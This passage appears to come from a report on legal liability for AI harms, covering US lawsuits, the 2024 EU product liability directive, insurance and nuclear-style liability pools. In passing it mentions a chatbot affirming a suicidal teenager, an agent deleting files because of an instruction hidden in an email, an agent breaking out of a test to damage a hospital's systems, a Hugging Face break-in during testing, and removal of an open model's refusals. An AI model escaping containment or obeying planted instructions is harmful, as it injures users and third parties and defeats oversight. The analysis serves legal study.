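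OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine had misused the product. It said that its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid bypassing its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against the company followed in California that month.

OpenAI had also acknowledged, in August 2025, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That admission matters to both the design and the warning claims, because a test of single questions would miss such a fault and users had no reason to suspect it. The hundred referrals to help count in OpenAI's favour under the warning claim, but they also show that the system detected the danger each time and continued the conversation.

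### Product, service or speech

Strict liability covers products, but companies that sell services are normally liable only for negligence, and speech has constitutional protection. Defendants therefore prefer to classify what they sell as a service or speech.

The older cases reached different results. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had eaten a poisonous species and needed liver transplants, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. Other courts had held the makers of faulty aeronautical charts strictly liable, but the 1991 court distinguished the charts as technical tools, more like a compass than a book. In 2020 another appeals court decided that a risk score used by New Jersey judges in bail decisions was not a product under state law.

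False statements about people fall under defamation law instead. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed the answer, and OpenAI had warned users that such errors happen.

Conway's distinction between design and ideas is easy to apply to a missing age check, but much harder to apply to M's behaviour in conversation. If the provider trains M to be agreeable because users like that, and M then agrees with a suicidal teenager, the reply is both a result of the design and an expression of an idea. Courts that follow *Garcia* will have to decide how much of a model's training counts as design.

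In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and let individuals sue their developers in federal court.

### The EU's new product liability law

EU lawmakers have already settled whether software is a product. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. M is therefore a product when offered as a chatbot or an agent, and a component when another company builds it into an app.

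Under the directive's single test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse and any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. A long list of possible side effects does not make an unsafe product safe, so a notice under the chat window that M makes mistakes would not protect M's provider.

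The directive still excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. An Austrian newspaper column mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a severe reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that the printed newspaper was not a defective product. A chatbot's provider may argue that bad advice from M is like the column. But because no author wrote M's advice, the better reading is probably that it comes from running software, which the directive covers. The argument for liability is strongest when advice is the product's whole purpose, as with the symptom app in the section on medical devices.

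The directive also limits the losses that victims can claim for. Only people can claim, not companies.

| What happens | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The symptom app tells a man with chest pain to rest, and he dies | Yes |
| A user develops a depression, medically recognised, because of a chatbot's design | Yes |
| M's agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless the family can restore them for free |
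| M's agent deletes a self-employed designer's client files | No, because they are professional data |
| M's agent sends a subscriber's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| M's agents leak a million mailboxes | Not by itself, though data-protection law may give a claim |
| A hiring tool built on M rejects applicants because of their ethnicity | Not by itself, though discrimination law may give a claim |

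The directive does not cover several of the harms that general-purpose models seem most likely to cause. *Agents IA* (2026), an article on the French AI news site ActuIA, reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details. A European who lost money this way would get no help from the directive.

### Updates, evidence and defences

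Under the 1985 law, a maker could avoid liability by showing that a defect had probably arisen after it put the product on the market. That defence made sense for a kettle, which the maker doesn't control after sale. The new directive removes it for defects caused by software updates, or by a lack of the updates needed for safety, as long as the software remains under the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates has control. M's provider can replace M at any time, so it is liable for defects in every monthly version, and nobody has to decide how large a change makes a new product. Releasing a better version does not in itself prove that the previous one was defective, so a company can fix a fault without thereby admitting it.

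The size of a change does matter for products already on sale. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the hazard. A provider could try to keep later updates from counting as substantial by writing a very broad risk assessment, much as a medical device maker lists future changes in a change control plan. Unlike that plan, the risk assessment would not have official approval.

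Suppose the widow of the man with chest pain sues. She has his phone and the conversation, but the company has the test results, the incident reports and the record of which version of M was running. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence and to present it in a form she can understand. The court must protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read the documents.

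If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes the app was defective. It also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes it caused the death if deaths of this kind typically result from such a defect.

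Another presumption, which may matter most for AI, applies when the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. She then need only show that a defect, or its connection with the death, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard. Courts in many European countries normally require a high degree of probability, so this lowers her burden of proof. The company can rebut every presumption.

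The company can also escape liability by proving one of several defences, such as that a legal requirement caused the defect. The most important for AI is the development-risk defence, which covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the most advanced knowledge available. What the company knew is irrelevant. M's provider might use this defence if an attacker found a completely new way past its safeguards. It could hardly use the defence for bad medical advice, since everyone in the industry knows that models sometimes give such advice, even if nobody can predict who will receive it.

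The victim's own negligence can reduce the company's liability, but a third party's wrongdoing does not if the product was also defective. The company cannot limit its liability to victims by contract, and no country may cap the amount.

### Which countries are ready

Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026, and many will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts. Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

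Germany's parliament passed the law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a software maker's blog post (Januschewsky, 2026). On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria still had only a ministry draft.

The delay can cost victims money, because an EU directive does not by itself give one private party rights against another. An Austrian hurt by a chatbot in January may have to sue under the old national law, or sue the state for the delay.

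The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft leaves out the development-risk defence, as Finnish law already does, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others keep it. M's provider may therefore be liable in Finland, but not in Sweden, for an attack that nobody could have foreseen. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger the easier standard of proof, and that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

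### The withdrawn AI liability rules

In 2022 the Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Victims would still have had to show that someone was careless, but courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that the carelessness led to the AI's output. Because the directive built on each country's general law of damages, it could have helped a rejected job applicant or a company, neither of whom can use the product directive.

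The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so on 6 October (Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues, 2026, *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux*). It was trying to simplify EU law at the time.

The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing in July 2026 renewed interest in liability. The product directive would probably not have covered the break-in, because the victim was a company and because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it had neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, a podcast interview (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, says some members of the European Parliament argue that such incidents exposed gaps in the law, because neither citizens nor businesses are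 fully protected when large companies run harmful experiments.

The Parliament debated the matter on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, "we call it cheap, dangerous junk" and hold the manufacturer liable. She wants a new act that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe does not need more regulation.

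Each side's argument has a weakness. The AI Act lets officials fine a provider, but a fine does not compensate Hugging Face or anyone else. And the directive already covers products like van Sparrentak's charger. Reviving the 2022 text would have helped victims of harm from testing only where they could show carelessness. Strict liability for harm that escapes from a laboratory would require a new law, closer to the rules that many countries apply to explosives or escaped wild animals. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so the idea has some support outside the left.

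### Tracing the cause

After a car crash, engineers can examine the brakes. After M gives bad advice, they can read the conversation if someone kept it, but it is harder to find out why M gave that advice. They could replay the dead man's messages to M 1,000 times. If M told him to rest in 400 of the replays, the design would clearly be at fault. If it did so in only two, the company could argue that M was right 99.8% of the time and that no rival did better. This test works only if the provider has kept that month's version of M and the app's hidden instructions and settings. A provider that deletes old versions destroys the evidence, perhaps unintentionally. The directive helps a little because it lets courts presume a defect when a product lacks legally required record-keeping.

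The victim must also show that the advice caused the harm. Suppose 100 users of the symptom app die of heart attacks in a year, and statisticians find that 70 would have died whatever the app had told them. The app then caused 30 deaths, but nobody knows which. Each family can show a 30% chance that the app was responsible. American law normally requires more than 50%, so all 100 families lose. If 200 users had died instead, the app would have caused 130 deaths, and each family could show a 65% chance. All 200 would win, and the company would pay for 70 deaths it did not cause. Courts have had the same difficulty with cancers blamed on chemicals. Conversation logs may help more than blood tests did in those cases, because they record what each person asked and when.

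M often reaches people through a chain of companies. In the symptom app, M's provider trained the model, the app company wrote its instructions, and the patient typed the question. Under American law, the supplier of a component generally isn't liable unless the component itself was defective or the supplier substantially helped integrate it into the finished product. M's provider would argue that M was a sound general model and the app company should not have sold it to heart patients, while the app company would argue that last month's update ruined a product that had passed its tests.

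The EU directive mostly keeps the widow out of this dispute. If the app and M were both defective, she can claim the full amount from either company, and the companies can settle the shares between themselves. The app company is also liable for M's updates if it consented to them, even if it had no time to test them. A small software company can agree with its customer that the customer will not seek reimbursement from it, but M's provider is too large for that rule.

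A school that uses an app becomes a manufacturer under the liability directive only if it substantially modifies the app and then supplies it to others or puts it into service. It may, however, become a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act if it changes the app's purpose to a high-risk one.

The chain of liability breaks more easily when the model's weights are free. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for its defects. The three people described in an earlier section who removed an open model's refusals would owe nothing under the directive if they gave the result away.

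When an agent causes harm, a court must also consider the user's instructions as a possible cause. If a subscriber tells M's agent to "clear out the old stuff" and it deletes ten years of photographs, the court has to decide whether the order was careless or the agent should have asked first. If the agent deletes them because of an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, the stranger is to blame but usually can't be found. The directive keeps the provider fully liable in that case if the agent was less resistant to such tricks than the public is entitled to expect. This is the right result because the provider, unlike the subscriber, can improve the agent's resistance.

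Deployers have tried to blame the software itself, as Air Canada did in a 2024 Canadian case. Its chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800, including interest and fees. The case was easy because the sum was small and a screenshot showed what the chatbot had said. A case involving an agent that took 4,000 steps overnight, using three other companies' tools, would be much harder.

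### A company that cannot pay

Suppose an AI company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company is worth $50 billion, it can pay at most that much in damages, so its expected payment is only $50 million a year, one twentieth of the expected harm. A safety programme that halved the risk for $100 million a year would prevent $500 million a year in expected harm but save the company only $25 million, so a company that considered only money would refuse it.

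Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it also applies to ordinary polluters and drunk drivers. The incentive is too weak even if every victim wins in court. A start-up with $10 million would face $10,000 a year in expected damages for the same risk, so it would have far less reason to be careful than a large company, although its model might be just as dangerous.

Character.AI was still facing lawsuits over the deaths of young users when it announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued the company at more than $1 billion. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, which still needs court approval.

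If ten families had each won $10 million, their claims would have totaled $100 million against assets worth about a third of that, and secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy would have been paid first. A bankruptcy filing also normally halts lawsuits against the company. The company says the service will keep running, so the chatbot may outlast the business that owed the damages. Google was also a defendant in the earlier cases, which shows the value of a rule that lets victims pursue a rich supplier when an app company cannot pay.

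The EU directive permits countries to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. It doesn't require any company to carry insurance.

### Damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should collect damages for AI catastrophes before they happen, while the company still exists to pay them. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the jury would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. He would also treat developing the most dangerous systems as an abnormally hazardous activity, like blasting with dynamite, so developers would be strictly liable for harm even if the system had no defect.

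Suppose an AI company's agent breaks out of a test and does $2 million of damage to a hospital's computers. Experts testify that the same escape had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk was $100 million, so the company would pay that on top of the $2 million. It could afford the bill, and after a few such cases it would have a good reason to pay for better containment.

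Critics object that most American states allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislatures would have to change the law. They also cite the Supreme Court, which said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the actual damage would be constitutional. That ratio would allow $18 million in this example, not $100 million. The Court said in 2007 that juries may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

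The figure of 1 in 10,000 is also a guess. In the cybersecurity study described in the section on nuclear licensing, human and simulated experts' estimates of the added risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. A tenfold error would make the award $10 million or $1 billion instead of $100 million. Juries would hear one expert from each side and pick a figure between the two estimates.

Near misses have no victim, so they would never reach a court, and a company that feared a large award would have a reason to hide them. The proposal would therefore work best alongside a duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment that exceed the likely damages.

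### Insurance

Lawmakers could instead require AI developers to buy insurance, as most countries require of drivers. The insurer would pay the victims and have its own reasons to check on the developer. After 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler company sold insurance against boiler explosions and sent engineers to inspect its customers' boilers, which became much safer. An insurer of M could similarly charge less to a provider that let outside testers in, and refuse to cover agents that hold customers' bank passwords.

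An insurer needs to know roughly how often accidents happen, and boilers exploded often enough for insurers to estimate this. For AI there are plenty of records of bad advice and leaked data, but none of catastrophes. Many insurers are withdrawing from AI coverage. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI.

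Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times. House fires mostly happen independently, but copies of M can all fail on the same day. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers about $100 billion in today's money, more than any other disaster, and a $1 trillion claim would be ten times that. The premium for full cover in the earlier example would have to be at least $1 billion a year, and no insurer could pay the claim. Compulsory insurance of, say, $5 billion would still be useful because it would cover nearly all the harms that have happened so far and bring the poorest companies into the system. But it would leave too little incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

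### The nuclear liability scheme

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover a large accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Today the owner of a power reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute as well, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5% surcharge for legal costs. They pay in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With about 95 reactors the two layers come to

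$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.166 billion ≈ $16.3 billion.

The owners owe nothing beyond that sum. If damages exceed it, Congress has promised to consider what further action is necessary, which might include spending taxpayers' money. In return for this limit, companies can be made to give up most of their defences after a serious accident, so victims need not prove carelessness. Congress extended the scheme in 2024 until the end of 2065.

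Nuclear plant owners have a reason to watch one another because each pays for the others' accidents. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors grade each plant, and the industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. This shared liability is a stronger incentive than the rivalry that supporters of a FINRA for AI rely on, since a lax competitor would cost the others money.

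Critics call the limit a subsidy because the public bears the rest of the risk without compensation. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at only about $600,000 per reactor a year, but that figure depends on how likely a very large accident is. The Fukushima accident cost Japan well over $100 billion, so the $16 billion limit would have covered only a small part of it.

The scheme would work less well for AI because so few companies would share the bill. If ten frontier developers each owed the same $166 million, the pool would hold less than $2 billion. Matching the nuclear pool would require about $1.6 billion from each, which the largest could pay. Covering the $1 trillion example would require $100 billion from each.

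The pool also works only if its other members can still pay after the accident. A flood at one reactor leaves the operator of another a thousand miles away able to pay, but an attack that defeats M may defeat its rivals' models too, and investors might abandon the whole industry at the same time. The scheme also couldn't collect from the start-up that published its weights and closed, unless the start-up had paid in before publication.

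Congress could copy the shared layer without the limit on liability. Developers would contribute to a pool and remain liable, up to everything they owned, for any damages the pool didn't cover. They would object, as nuclear companies did in 1957, that no investor would accept this. Reactor owners needed the limit because nobody would build without it, but AI companies have raised hundreds of billions of dollars without one.
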